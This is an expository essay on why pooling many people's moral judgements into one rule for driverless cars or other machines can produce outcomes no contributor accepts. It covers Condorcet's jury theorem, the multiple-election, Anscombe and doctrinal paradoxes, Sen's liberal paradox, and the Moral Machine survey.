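# Why aggregate moral preferences can produce outcomes that no individual would accept, in machine decision-making

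## What it means to pool moral judgements for a machine

Pooling moral judgements means asking many people what would be right in some kind of situation, then combining their answers into one rule for a machine to follow. Researchers have proposed this for driverless cars and for allocating donor kidneys, and companies that train language models on human ratings do a version of it. A rule made this way can closely reflect people's answers and still select outcomes that none of them would accept.

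A driverless car's brakes have failed. If it keeps its course, it will hit a wall and kill its three passengers, one of them a young girl. If it swerves, it will kill an athlete and his dog, who are crossing against a red light. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) presents this dilemma and describes a prototype that would settle it by something like a vote. Nobody in the car or on the crossing has a say at that moment. The software applies a rule computed long before from the answers of strangers who had visited a website, the Moral Machine, and said which of two groups a car should spare.

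A *contributor* is a person whose answers go into such a rule. An *aggregation rule* is the procedure that turns many people's judgements into one decision or ranking, and the most familiar is majority voting. The *pooled rule* is the resulting decision rule that the machine follows. The distinction between the last two matters because a fair aggregation rule can produce a bad pooled rule, just as a fair election can lead to a cruel law.

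### Four senses of "no individual would accept"

The phrase covers at least four different situations.

- *Chosen by nobody*: no contributor selected the outcome or rule as a whole. Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998), in *The paradox of multiple elections*, give the example of a California ballot on which not one voter was on the winning side of every proposition.
- *Unanimously dispreferred*: every contributor ranks another available option above the one selected, and it is the same other option for all of them. This would be so if the car hit the wall although every contributor, shown these two outcomes, wanted it to swerve.
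- *Rejected as a policy*: contributors accept the choice in a single case but not as a standing rule for all cases. Someone might let a car swerve once to miss a baby and hit an old man, yet refuse a rule under which, as the philosopher Jaques (2019), in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, puts it, the elderly could no longer safely cross a supermarket car park.
- *Rejected by those it falls on*: people endorse the rule for others but not when they bear its cost. Respondents in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015) agreed that cars which sacrifice their passengers for the greater good are the most moral, but put their likelihood of buying one that would sacrifice them and a relative at a median of 19, against 50 for a self-protective car.

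Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others. Comparing the complete ballots with the result is enough to show that nobody chose an outcome. That finding is weak, because it also holds for a compromise that every contributor ranked second, which most of them might be happy with. A unanimously dispreferred outcome is much harder to defend. Voting theory's *unanimity* or *Pareto condition* forbids it: if everyone prefers A to B, the pooled rule must not rank B above A. Showing a breach requires every contributor's ranking of the options or a proof that the aggregation rule permits such a result.

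Ballots and proofs cannot show whether people would reject an outcome as a policy. Testing that requires asking the same people about both the single case and the standing rule, then comparing their answers. Jaques uses the car park to argue about what a policy would do to a society, but did not survey anyone about it. Testing whether the people affected would reject an outcome also requires two questions, one asking respondents to answer as onlookers and the other as passengers. Even a large gap between those answers would not show that no individual accepts the outcome, because with a median of 19, some people may still be willing to buy the car.

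### Why anyone would want to do this

A self-driving car needs some rule, and if the people contributing judgements do not supply it, a few programmers will. Noothigattu and colleagues observe that philosophers have argued for centuries over which ethical principles are true, so engineers have no agreed specification to write into the software. They use society's pooled opinion in its place.

Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, identifies three reasons for proposals of this kind. The procedural reason is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Baum quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". The abstention reason is less noble, because it comes from some designers' wish to avoid ethical questions by leaving them to everyone else. The wise-crowd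 reason is that many people reach better answers than one person.

Baum points out that the procedural and wise-crowd reasons are hard to reconcile. The claim that a crowd judges better requires a standard for "better". If that standard is the crowd's own view, the argument is circular. If it is anything else, the designer has already chosen an ethical view, and the procedural reason for pooling was to avoid that choice.

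The Moral Machine team takes a more cautious position in Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*. They reject the idea that whatever is popular is right, and offer crowdsourced answers as extra information for policymakers. Officials would still write the rule and could discard answers they find repugnant. The difficulties of pooling judgements are greatest when the pooled answer is built directly into the machine.

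### Do moral mistakes wash out?

The boldest claim for pooling is that it could make a machine morally better than the people it learned from. Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) raised this possibility in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, in response to the worry that a system trained on human judgements could at best match human morality. They argued that it might do better, for example because individuals' "idiosyncratic moral mistakes" are "washed out in the aggregate". They did not test this, though mathematics more than two centuries old could support it.

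In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, studied a group that votes between two options, one of which is correct. Suppose that each of *n* voters, with *n* odd, is right with probability *p*, and that one voter's being right makes no difference to another's chances. The probability that the majority is right is then

$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

which adds up the chances of every possible correct majority. Condorcet's jury theorem states that if *p* is above one half, this number rises as the group grows and approaches 1. With three voters who are each right 60% of the time it is 0.648. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, give 0.753 for 11 such voters, 0.926 for 51 and 0.979 for 101. So 101 people who each get two questions in five wrong will, as a majority, be right about 98% of the time.

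Adding two voters to a group shows why. They can change the result only if the group was split by a single vote, which means that all the earlier votes but one cancel. In that case, the remaining vote is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the new voters correct a wrong majority with probability (1 − *p*)*p*² and overturn a right one with probability *p*(1 − *p*)². At *p* = 0.6 these probabilities are 0.144 and 0.096, so adding the pair makes the group more likely to be right.

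At *p* = 0.4, each added pair of voters makes the majority less likely to be right, and 101 independent voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only about 2% of the time. A bigger group amplifies its members' existing tendency, but slowly when that tendency is slight. In List and Goodin's figures, when voters are each right 51% of the time, the probability of a correct majority is 0.580 with 101 voters and only 0.737 with 1,001.

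A car may have more than two options. List and Goodin prove a version of the result for this case, in which the option with the most votes wins. It holds even if each voter is right less than half the time, provided that each is more likely to vote for the correct option than for any single wrong one.

Majority voting works when individuals beat chance and their errors are not highly correlated, according to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a study of joint human and machine decisions. A secret ballot stops people from copying each other, but their errors can still be correlated. *Jury Theorems*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that people who never communicate still share evidence, language and habits of thought, which push their errors in the same direction. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in a handbook chapter also titled *Jury Theorems*, imagine an innocent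 defendant who looks exactly like the murderer on the security footage. Almost every juror would get that case wrong, even if the jury had a thousand more members.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose four moral questions in five are straightforward, and each contributor has a 70% chance of getting each of them right, but the fifth is misleading, and the chance drops to 30%. The average contributor is right 62% of the time. Condorcet's formula, applied to that average, predicts that a huge crowd will almost always be right. But the crowd will get the four straightforward questions right and almost certainly get the fifth wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed 80%. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove more generally that larger groups do better, up to a ceiling set by how often the shared circumstances point people towards the truth.

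Moral surveys introduce common causes of their own, because every contributor sees the same sketch of the same dilemma. Jaques argues that when a scenario labels its figures as doctors or homeless people and gives little other information, it prompts people to choose from bias. A million more answers to that sketch would make the bias look more solid without correcting it. The law professor James Grimmelmann makes a similar point in The Outline's *What would the average human do?*, arguing that pooling people's judgements makes an AI ethical or unethical in the same way that large numbers of people are.

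In defence of pooling, Dietrich and Spiekermann note that being wrong more often than chance is unstable, since a voter who noticed it could reverse every judgement and become competent. This is a fair point about weather forecasts, but it is less reassuring in ethics, where nobody confirms which judgements were right and a contributor with a systematic bias may never discover it.

*Real disagreement.* Condorcet's theorem also assumes that one option is correct whatever the group decides. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, this does not require moral truths that exist independently of people. Standards that a society has constructed for itself would be enough, as long as they were in place before the vote. Many critics doubt that questions of value have even that kind of correct answer.

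Suppose that 60% of contributors believe a car owes most to the passengers who trusted it, and 40% believe it owes most to people outside who never agreed to the risk. If neither side has made a mistake, there are no errors to cancel, and adding contributors only measures the size of each group more precisely. If we define the correct answer as whatever most people prefer, a large vote will usually find it, but we can no longer claim that pooling makes a machine morally better.

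One cannot tell from the votes alone whether contributors hold different values or are imperfectly judging the same moral truth. Two moral camps could produce a 60:40 split, but so, on average, would independent voters who are each right 60% of the time. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) describes a related pattern for people who consult several AI systems at once, in which disagreement becomes more frequent as advisers are added, even while the majority becomes more reliable. One therefore cannot safely infer that contributors hold different values because they disagree, or that they have found the truth because a clear majority agrees.

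It is hard to say what could serve as an outside check on pooled moral judgements. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) pools the judgements of several language models and, having no objective ground truth, compares the results with another set of opinions, those of human annotators. The paper warns that annotators disagree with one another and have biases too.

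### Whose views, measured how, combined how

Baum also objects that society has no single aggregate moral view for a machine to discover, which would be true even if every contributor were wise. It has many, depending on how the aggregate is calculated, and somebody has to choose the method. Baum divides this choice into *standing* (whose views count), *measurement* (how to find out what those views are) and *aggregation* (how to combine them). Designers cannot leave these decisions to the process itself, because it cannot start without them. For example, American women first gained the vote through a vote by men. Baum therefore thinks the abstention reason fails outright, because a designer who hands ethics over to the crowd has already made several large ethical choices.

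**Standing.** A car that learns its driving style from its occupants gives no one else a say, and may drive faster and pollute more as a result. Baum cites a study in which the energy efficiency of driverless cars varied by 13% per mile depending on their programming, which would amount to a lot of energy across the world's cars. About a quarter of humanity is under 15, and a scheme that used the usual voting age would exclude them all, including the young girl in the car with no brakes. Future generations cannot answer a survey, so someone would have to speak for them or they would be left out.

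The way designers measure people's values can change what a machine learns from them. Baum imagines an environmentalist who likes to drive fast. Software that learned from her driving record would speed, while software that learned from a questionnaire would save fuel. Either could be said to reflect her real values. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The rates ran from −6%, where the future counts for more than the present, to infinity, where it counts for nothing, and much of that variation seems to come from how people were asked. A designer who asks people only about single crashes, and only as onlookers, will not learn whether they would reject the same choices as a general policy or as the people affected.

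Equal votes ignore how strongly people feel. Yudkowsky suggested that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, but the designer would then need a way to compare how strongly different people feel. Prohibitions, which are moral limits that their holders will not trade for any benefit, make this harder. In Baum's example, one person holds that nobody may ever pollute excessively, and another that nobody may ever be told how to drive. If the designer measures these prohibitions by strength, both are infinite and they oppose each other. Baum accepts that the designer can cap them, but a cap distorts what those people believe, because it treats their limits as ones that a large enough benefit could outweigh.

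Counting every interaction instead of every person gives more influence to people who interact more. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it, and a vocal minority taught it obscenities that many other people did not want. Baum thinks one vote per person might have worked better there, though equal votes also leave minorities unprotected from the majority.

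## Proofs that majority votes can produce a rule nobody chose

When everyone's vote counts equally, the result can still be unacceptable to every voter, not just to a minority. Suppose that three people, Asha, Ben and Carol, write a driverless car's crash rule by voting on three clauses. The first would let the car sacrifice its passengers to save more people outside. The second would let it swerve into a bystander who was in no danger, again to save more people. The third would let it spare the young ahead of the old. Each person accepts two clauses and rejects one, and no two people reject the same clause.

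| | Sacrifice passengers | Hit a bystander | Favour the young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | yes | yes | no |
| Ben | yes | no | yes |
| Carol | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

Every clause passes by two votes to one, so the pooled rule permits all three things, even though nobody voted for that rule as a whole.

How bad this is depends on what each voter meant by "no". If Asha merely finds the age clause unattractive, she may be content with a rule that gives her two clauses out of three. If Ben and Carol feel the same way about the clauses they opposed, the rule is a decent compromise. But all three could cast the same ballots and mean each "no" as a prohibition. Asha would then refuse any rule that ranks lives by age, whatever else it contains, Ben would refuse any rule that lets the car hit a bystander, and Carol would refuse any rule that lets it sacrifice its passengers.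 All three would reject the rule they had just passed and prefer a car that brakes in its lane and does none of these things, because that is the only one of the eight possible packages that breaks nobody's prohibition.

The example works even without a prohibition, as long as each person cares more about the clause they rejected than about the other two together. Benoît and Kornhauser (2009), in *Only a Dictatorship is Efficient or Neutral*, use the same pattern of votes in a local election for sheriff, judge and fire chief. They point out that the winning team looks popular, since every voter backed two of its three members and every winner took two-thirds of the vote. But if each voter cares that much about the one post they lost, they would all prefer the three losing candidates.

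### From nobody's choice to everybody's loss

Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker called this pattern the paradox of multiple elections. It occurs when the package that wins item by item gets the fewest votes as a package, or ties for the fewest. They attribute this to counting each item separately, which leaves out how each person's answers fit together. Asha's two "yes" votes help pass the full rule just as they would if she wanted all of it.

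Brams and colleagues also found a scoring system that always selects the same package as the item-by-item count. Each ballot gives a package one point for every clause on which the two agree and subtracts one for every clause on which they differ. In the crash-rule example, the full rule gets one point from each person, for a total of three. Asha's own package gets three points from her and minus one each from Ben and Carol, for a total of one, and Ben's and Carol's packages also score one. The package in which the car only brakes scores minus three. Brams and colleagues note that this system is a version of the Borda count, a voting rule that scores an option by how often people prefer it to the others. The system treats every clause as equally important to every person, so Asha's prohibition lowers the full rule's score by only one point, and Ben's mild approval of the same clause cancels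 that out.

Özkal-Sanver and Sanver (2003), in *Ensuring Pareto Optimality by Referendum Voting*, assumed that each person's view of one proposal does not depend on what happens to the others. They proved that a voting rule can then guarantee that voters never all prefer another package to the outcome if, and only if, the rule always picks a package that at least one person voted for.

The proof has two cases. If the outcome matches somebody's ballot, that person likes it best, so no other package can be better for everyone. If it matches nobody's ballot, every voter disagrees with it on at least one proposal. That proposal could matter more to each voter than all the others combined, in which case everyone would prefer the exact opposite of the outcome. A designer who finds that nobody chose the pooled rule therefore cannot tell from the ballots alone whether everyone dislikes it, and can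 no longer rule that out.

With two proposals and an odd number of voters, majority voting provides the guarantee. The majorities on the two proposals each contain more than half of the voters, so at least one person belongs to both. Three majorities need not have anyone in common, as the crash rule illustrates. Özkal-Sanver and Sanver proved that with three or more proposals, or an even number of voters, no method can provide the guarantee if it treats voters alike and decides every proposal separately by the same rule. Benoît and Kornhauser showed that even if some votes count for more than others and each item has its own voting rule, the only item-by-item method that always avoids unanimously dispreferred outcomes for three or more items is a dictatorship, in which one person's favourite always wins.

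These proofs show that a bad outcome is possible, but Özkal-Sanver and Sanver left open how often it happens. They also found that it cannot happen if everyone gives all proposals equal importance. Each person then ranks packages by the number of proposals on which they disagree. Majority voting produces the smallest total number of disagreements, so no other package can be better for everyone. Pooling preferences clause by clause is therefore safest when people are willing to trade issues against one another, and riskiest when each person refuses to compromise on a different issue.

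Majority voting can produce even worse results when voters' views on one clause depend on another. Carol, for example, might allow the car to sacrifice its passengers only if it may also hit bystanders, so that everyone shares the risk. Lacy and Niou (2000) report in *A Problem with Referendums* that when views are linked in this way, majority voting can select the package that everyone ranks last. Voting on the clauses one after another prevents that extreme result, as does letting voters trade votes.

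### The California ballots

The best-known evidence from a real election comes from the California ballot of November 1990, which contained 28 statewide propositions on subjects from child care to term limits. Brams and colleagues analysed images of the ballots that about 1.8 million people cast in Los Angeles County. In the county, 11 of the propositions passed and 17 failed, a combination that no voter had chosen.

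The researchers cautioned against making too much of this result, because 28 yes-or-no questions allow 2²⁸ combinations, about 268 million. With fewer than two million voters, more than 99% of the combinations were bound to get no votes, even if every ballot had been different. Abstentions made a match even less likely, because a ballot with any proposition left blank could not match the result, and between 7.1% and 16.3% of voters skipped each proposition. The most common ballot was entirely blank (1.75% of voters), followed by "no" on every proposition (1.72%).

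Three environmental bond measures on the same ballot are more informative, because three questions allow only eight combinations. The county's voters passed the first and third and rejected the second. Fewer than 6% had voted for that combination, which ranked fifth out of eight. The two largest groups each favored a coherent policy, with about 26% voting for all three bonds and 25% for none.

Even so, we cannot tell from the ballots whether people were unhappy with the mixture, because voting on separate questions does not record how people rank whole packages. A supporter of all three bonds might have been glad to get two. Brams and colleagues similarly caution that although the winning package in one of their invented examples is nobody's first choice, most voters would not necessarily prefer one of the more popular packages.

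### When most people are on the losing side

In 1976 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a different failure, in which a majority of voters disagree with the majority's decision on most issues. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) illustrates it with five voters and three issues.

| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 |
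|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | yes | no | no |
| Voter 2 | no | yes | no |
| Voter 3 | no | no | yes |
| Voter 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| Voter 5 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

Each issue passes by three votes to two. But voters 1, 2 and 3 each disagree with two of the three decisions. If the issues matter equally to them, they would vote down the whole package and would approve its exact opposite.

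This is almost the reverse of what happened to Asha, Ben and Carol. Two of the five voters chose this package and would object to replacing it with its opposite. Asha, Ben and Carol each agreed with most of their rule, and all three would have approved it if the clauses had mattered equally to them. A designer who checks for only one of these problems can miss the other.

Ostrogorski's paradox, named after the political scientist Moisey Ostrogorski, is a milder version. Baharav and colleagues define it as a case in which the issue-by-issue result would lose a majority vote to some other package, not necessarily its opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes it with two candidates. One takes the majority's side on every issue, and the other always takes the minority's side. The second candidate wins because more voters agree with that candidate on most issues.

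Carl Wagner proved in 1983 that Anscombe's paradox cannot occur if the winning side's share of the vote, averaged over all the issues, is at least three-quarters. In the paradox, more than half of the voters each disagree with more than half of the decisions. Even if the other voters agree with every decision, the winning side's average share must be below three-quarters. In the table, it is nine votes out of 15, or 60%.

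Gilbert Laffond and Jean Lainé found another condition, which limits how much voters may differ from each other. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2023) reports their result that the paradox cannot occur if every pair of voters disagrees on less than √2 − 1 (about 41.4%) of the issues. Voters 1 and 2 in the table disagree on two of the three issues, which is above this limit.

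Both conditions amount to broad agreement, which is least likely on the hard cases that lead designers to consult the public. Meeting them also does not guarantee a rule that people with prohibitions can accept. If 100 contributors vote on 100 clauses and each rejects a different one, every clause passes by 99 votes to one. Any two contributors disagree on only two clauses, so the vote meets both conditions. But if each rejection is a prohibition, the pooled rule is unacceptable to all 100 people.

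Requiring a larger majority for each clause can prevent this, but the threshold has to rise with the number of clauses. If each of *k* clauses needs more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the vote, then fewer than one contributor in *k* rejects any clause that passes. Even added together across all the clauses, these contributors are fewer than the whole group, so at least one person accepts every clause that passes. For three clauses the threshold is two-thirds, and for 28 it is over 96%. A designer who adopted this rule would end up with few clauses, and could be sure only that at least one contributor accepts them all.

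### Questions that depend on one another

So far, each person could hold any combination of views without contradiction. But when questions are logically connected, a series of majority votes can produce contradictory results. Suppose a hospital's triage software should give the last ventilator to a patient if and only if the patient will die without it and is likely to survive with it. Three doctors accept that rule but disagree about a particular patient.

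| | Will die without it | Likely to survive with it | Give the ventilator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Doctor 2 | no | yes | no |
| Doctor 3 | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each doctor is consistent, but by majority vote both conditions hold and the patient should not get the ventilator, which contradicts the rule they all accept. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, because it can arise in a court where several judges must decide both whether a defendant did something and whether a contract forbade it. The patient gets the ventilator if the software pools the doctors' answers about the conditions and works out the decision from those, but not if it pools their decisions.

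With a third condition, such as that no other patient needs the ventilator more, the software can reach a decision that every doctor rejects. If each of the three doctors doubts a different condition, every condition still passes by two votes to one. Software that pools the votes on each condition would then give the patient the ventilator, although all three doctors would refuse. In a larger group, if a separate fifth of the members doubts each of the three conditions, every condition gets 80% support while 60% of the group opposes the decision.

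Neither method is clearly better. Pooling the conditions gives the machine reasons that support what it does, so it can apply the same standard to the next patient. Pooling the decisions respects what people would do, but may leave the machine with no consistent explanation. The designer, not the contributors, also has to make this choice.

The Marquis de Condorcet, whose jury theorem is the best argument for pooling judgments, also discovered that majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose a car can stay in its lane, swerve left or swerve right. One contributor ranks the options in that order. A second prefers left, then right, then staying, and a third prefers right, then staying, then left. By two votes to one, the group prefers staying to left, left to right, and right to staying. Whatever the car does, two of the three contributors would have preferred the same alternative.

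This may have happened in the US House of Representatives in 1846, over a proposal to ban slavery in land acquired from Mexico. Brams and colleagues use the political scientist William Riker's reconstruction of members' preferences, in which the House preferred a $2 million appropriation with the ban to one without it by 93 to 79. It preferred the appropriation without the ban to doing nothing by roughly 130 to 42, and doing nothing to the appropriation with the ban by 107 to 65. Brams and colleagues show that such a cycle is a special case of their paradox. If we treat the three comparisons as yes-or-no questions, the majority's answers form a combination that no consistent person would give.

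A cycle also gives power to whoever decides the order of the votes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three voters rank four candidates. The first voter's ranking is B > D > C > A, the second's is A > B > D > C, and the third's is C > A > B > D. If a chairman first puts A against B, then the winner against C, and then that winner against D, A beats B, C beats A, and D beats C, each by two votes to one. D wins, although all three voters prefer B to D.

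*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004) examines whether such paradoxes occur only under majority voting. The economist Kenneth Arrow had shown in 1951 that, for rankings of three or more options, Condorcet's cycle is one instance of a general problem that affects every aggregation rule meeting a few mild conditions. List and Pettit had proved a related theorem in 2002 for connected yes-or-no questions like the doctors'. A designer who replaces the majority vote with another formula can therefore avoid such problems only by giving up one of the conditions.

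### Why individual rights can also fail

Giving Carol a veto over sacrificing passengers would take that question away from the majority. But the economist Amartya Sen showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that rights of this kind can also lead to an outcome that everyone ranks below another. "Paretian" refers to the Pareto, or unanimity, condition, and a "liberal" here is someone who thinks each person should have the final say over at least some private matter.

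Sen's example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, Prude and Lewd. The book can go to either of them or to nobody.

1. Prude would most like nobody to read it. Failing that, he would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it.
2. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, which he would find amusing or improving. Next best is to read it himself, and the worst outcome is for nobody to read it.
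3. What Lewd reads is his own business, so his preference settles the choice between "Lewd reads it" and "nobody reads it". He prefers to read it.
4. What Prude reads is his own business too, so his preference settles the choice between "Prude reads it" and "nobody reads it". He prefers that nobody does.
5. Putting these together, "Lewd reads it" comes first, "nobody reads it" second and "Prude reads it" last. As Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) tells the story, a planner who respects both rights gives the book to Lewd.
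6. But both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it".

If the planner also applies the unanimity condition, "Prude reads it" must rank above "Lewd reads it", and the three options form a cycle. As Econlib explains, society then has no best option, because each one ranks below another. The planner has to violate a right or overrule a unanimous preference.

Many people will think Lewd should get the book. He wants to read it and Prude does not, and they agree on the opposite only because each is meddling in the other's life. On this view, the example is a stronger objection to the unanimity condition than to rights. One could, for instance, apply the condition when people choose a system of rights, and then respect those rights even if everyone regrets a particular result.

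That reply is reasonable for books but harder to apply to a crash rule. A designer could ignore Prude's opinion of Lewd's reading and still know what Prude wants for himself. Respondents to a moral survey mostly say what should happen to other people, so a designer who discarded those preferences would have little left to combine.

Other changes to Sen's assumptions have not removed the conflict either. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* finds a version of it in philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom. Mapping Ignorance reports a proof by philosopher Hun Chung that the conflict can persist even when the theory allows people to understand and describe the same events differently. So a veto can protect Carol from the majority, but the designer still has to check what several vetoes produce together.

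### Voting on the whole rule

The most direct remedy is to put the finished package to a vote, which it survives if its opponents do not outnumber its supporters. Such a package is easy to find, because if most voters oppose a package because they disagree with most of it, the same voters will support its opposite. Finding one that also follows the majority's view on the separate issues is harder.

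Constantinescu and Wattenhofer therefore look for the package that would pass a vote and differs as little as possible from the issue-by-issue result. In Anscombe's table, changing one decision is enough. If the third decision becomes "no", voters 1, 2, 4 and 5 each agree with two of the three decisions, and the package passes by four votes to one. The revised package matches eight of the 15 individual opinions, compared with nine for the original.

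In general, with *t* issues, some surviving package differs from the issue-by-issue result on at most (*t* − 1)/2 of them, rounded down. *The Price of Majority Support* (Fritsch and Wattenhofer, 2022) had shown that no better guarantee is possible. The guarantee is modest, since with 28 propositions the compromise might have to reverse 13 of the majority's decisions. The loss can be much smaller when measured by how often voters' opinions on individual issues match the outcome, because the reversed decisions may have had only narrow majorities. For three issues, Fritsch and Wattenhofer proved that some package with majority support always has at least five-sixths as many matches as the issue-by-issue result.

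Constantinescu and Wattenhofer also devised a reasonably fast method for finding a package within the guaranteed distance. They proved that determining whether an even closer package exists is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Baharav and colleagues proved a similar result for checking whether any rival package could beat the issue-by-issue outcome. They see an advantage in this, because critics would find it equally hard to identify the rival.

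They also give a quick test that identifies some electorates in which no rival package can beat the issue-by-issue result. The result holds if everyone gives the issues the same relative importance and the issues can be put in order, with some of them reworded as their opposites, so that each person's "yes" votes form an unbroken run from one end of the list.

If Asha, Ben and Carol treat all the clauses as equally important, the full rule passes unanimously and needs no repair. But if each rejects any rule containing the clause they prohibit, a majority vote on the whole rule does not satisfy them all. The full rule loses unanimously. Removing one clause satisfies only the person who prohibited it, so the rule still loses by two votes to one. Removing two wins a majority, but the remaining clause violates the third person's prohibition. To find the braking rule that suits everyone, the designer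 must require unanimous consent or ask how much each clause matters.

Baharav and colleagues study what happens when voters do report how much each issue matters. Each voter divides a total weight of 1 among the issues, and supports a package if it matches their views on issues that carry more than half of that weight. Suppose Asha, Ben and Carol each put 0.6 on the clause they reject and 0.2 on each of the others. Every clause now has a weight of 0.4 in favour and 0.6 against, so all three fail and the car brakes in its lane, as everyone wanted.

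Baharav and colleagues show that if everyone gives the issues the same weights, some surviving package always agrees with the issue-by-issue result on issues carrying more than half of the total weight. This guarantee does not hold when people's weights differ. In a small example based on their construction, five voters consider two clauses, and all five favour the second. Two voters favour the first clause and put 0.9 of their weight on it, while three oppose it and put 0.55 of theirs on it. The first clause passes because the weight in favour is 1.8 and the weight against is 1.65. But each of the three opponents has more than half of their weight on that clause, so they will vote down any package that includes it.

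The people who feel most strongly have carried the clause, but a majority rejects the result. In this example, the first clause has 69% of the average voter's weight, and every package that survives a majority vote decides it against the weighted result. Baharav and colleagues prove that this gap can grow as one issue gains weight. In some cases where a single issue has 90% of the average weight, every surviving package agrees with the weighted result only on issues that together have at most 10% of that weight.

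## Survey experiments on whom a driverless car should spare

The voting proofs start from completed ballots. No ballots exist on how a driverless car should crash, so researchers have to write the questions, and their choice of questions limits the answers people can give. The largest survey of this kind is the Moral Machine, the website that supplied the judgements for Noothigattu and colleagues' prototype.

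### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza et al., 2018) analyses 39.61 million decisions that visitors to its website made between June 2016 and December 2017. About 2.3 million people from 233 countries and territories took part, and the site was available in ten languages. The researchers recruited participants by designing the site as a game and letting players share their results with friends, rather than by drawing a sample. They hoped the site would spread online, and it did.

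A session consisted of 13 dilemmas. In each one, a driverless car's brakes have failed, and it can either stay on course or swerve. One choice kills a group of one to five characters, and the other kills a different group. Visitors were asked "What should the self-driving car do?" and clicked on a drawing of the outcome they preferred. They could not answer that the difference between the two groups should not matter.

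Software assembled the dilemmas from 20 characters, among them a baby in a stroller, a homeless person, an executive, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Each session included two dilemmas on each of six attributes:

- humans or pets
- more characters or fewer
- younger or older
- female or male
- fit or large
- higher or lower social status

The thirteenth dilemma was entirely random. The software also varied whether sparing a group required the car to swerve, whether the group's members were passengers or pedestrians, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The possible combinations came to about 26 million dilemmas, so a visitor was very unlikely to see the same one twice.

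To separate the nine attributes, the researchers used conjoint analysis, a method for estimating how much each feature of an option matters when several features vary at once. It works because the software assigned the features at random. Young groups were as likely as old ones to be in the path of the car, for example, so a difference in how often visitors spared them cannot be due to where they stood. The result for each attribute is called an average marginal component effect. For age it is

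$$\text{effect}=P(\text{spared}\mid\text{younger})-P(\text{spared}\mid\text{older})$$

The difference between the probabilities of sparing the younger and older groups was 0.49. Every age dilemma set a younger group against an older one, so the two probabilities add up to 1, and visitors must have spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time. Awad and colleagues report in their supplement that the smallest of the nine effects, a preference for letting the car stay on course, was 0.06. This corresponds to a split of 53 to 47.

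The preferences for sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer were stronger than the preference for sparing the young. Sparing people who cross legally ranked fourth, followed by sparing people of higher status, fit people and women, in that order. Awad and colleagues plot the effects of status, fitness and gender but do not give figures for them. They describe all three effects as clear but weaker than that of age.

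In the published figure, "status" covers only the dilemmas about homeless people and executives. The software originally grouped characters by "social value", with criminals and homeless people at the bottom and doctors, executives and pregnant women at the top. The researchers wrote that they did not endorse valuing any person above another.

The effect sizes depend on which groups the researchers chose to pair. Until late in the project, the software always paired young with old and fit with large, so visitors could hardly avoid the contrast. The researchers later added some dilemmas in which the two groups were alike, but left them out of the main results. Awad and colleagues estimate that giving those dilemmas equal weight would roughly halve the effects of species, age, gender, fitness and status, and would increase the effects of swerving, legality and being a passenger. The figure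 of 0.49 therefore measures how people choose when the question is about age, not how much age matters in their view of crashes generally.

The sample was also unusual. About 70% of the visitors who gave demographic information were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. When the researchers reweighted the American answers to match census figures for age, sex, income and education, only the small preference for pedestrians over passengers changed much. This is reassuring, but the reweighting assumes that a 60-year-old woman who plays the Moral Machine, for example, thinks like one who does not.

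Reweighting the global sample is harder. Weighting countries equally would give Luxembourg as much influence as China, while weighting them by population would let a few large countries dominate. The researchers considered both options but decided not to reweight the responses, and they acknowledge that all three choices are open to criticism. This is Baum's problem of standing, which remains even in a survey of 2.3 million people.

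### What an average effect hides

Suppose that person *i* spares the younger group with probability *pᵢ*, and that everyone answers equally many questions. The effect of age is then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(2p_i-1)$$

Someone who always spares the young contributes 1 to this average, someone who always spares the old contributes −1, and someone who ignores age contributes 0, so very different populations can have the same average.

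| Population | Effect of age |
|---|---|
| Everyone leans towards the young and spares them 74.5% of the time | 0.49 |
| 74.5% always spare the young and 25.5% always spare the old | 0.49 |
| 49% always spare the young and 51% ignore age | 0.49 |

In all three cases, a car that follows the majority will spare the young every time. In the first, this turns a general leaning into an absolute rule. In the second, it always overrules a quarter of the contributors. In the third, the car always decides by age, even though most contributors wanted it to ignore age.

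One session cannot show whether a visitor takes age into account, because only two of its dilemmas are designed to test age. Somebody who ignores age has a one in four chance of sparing the younger group both times.

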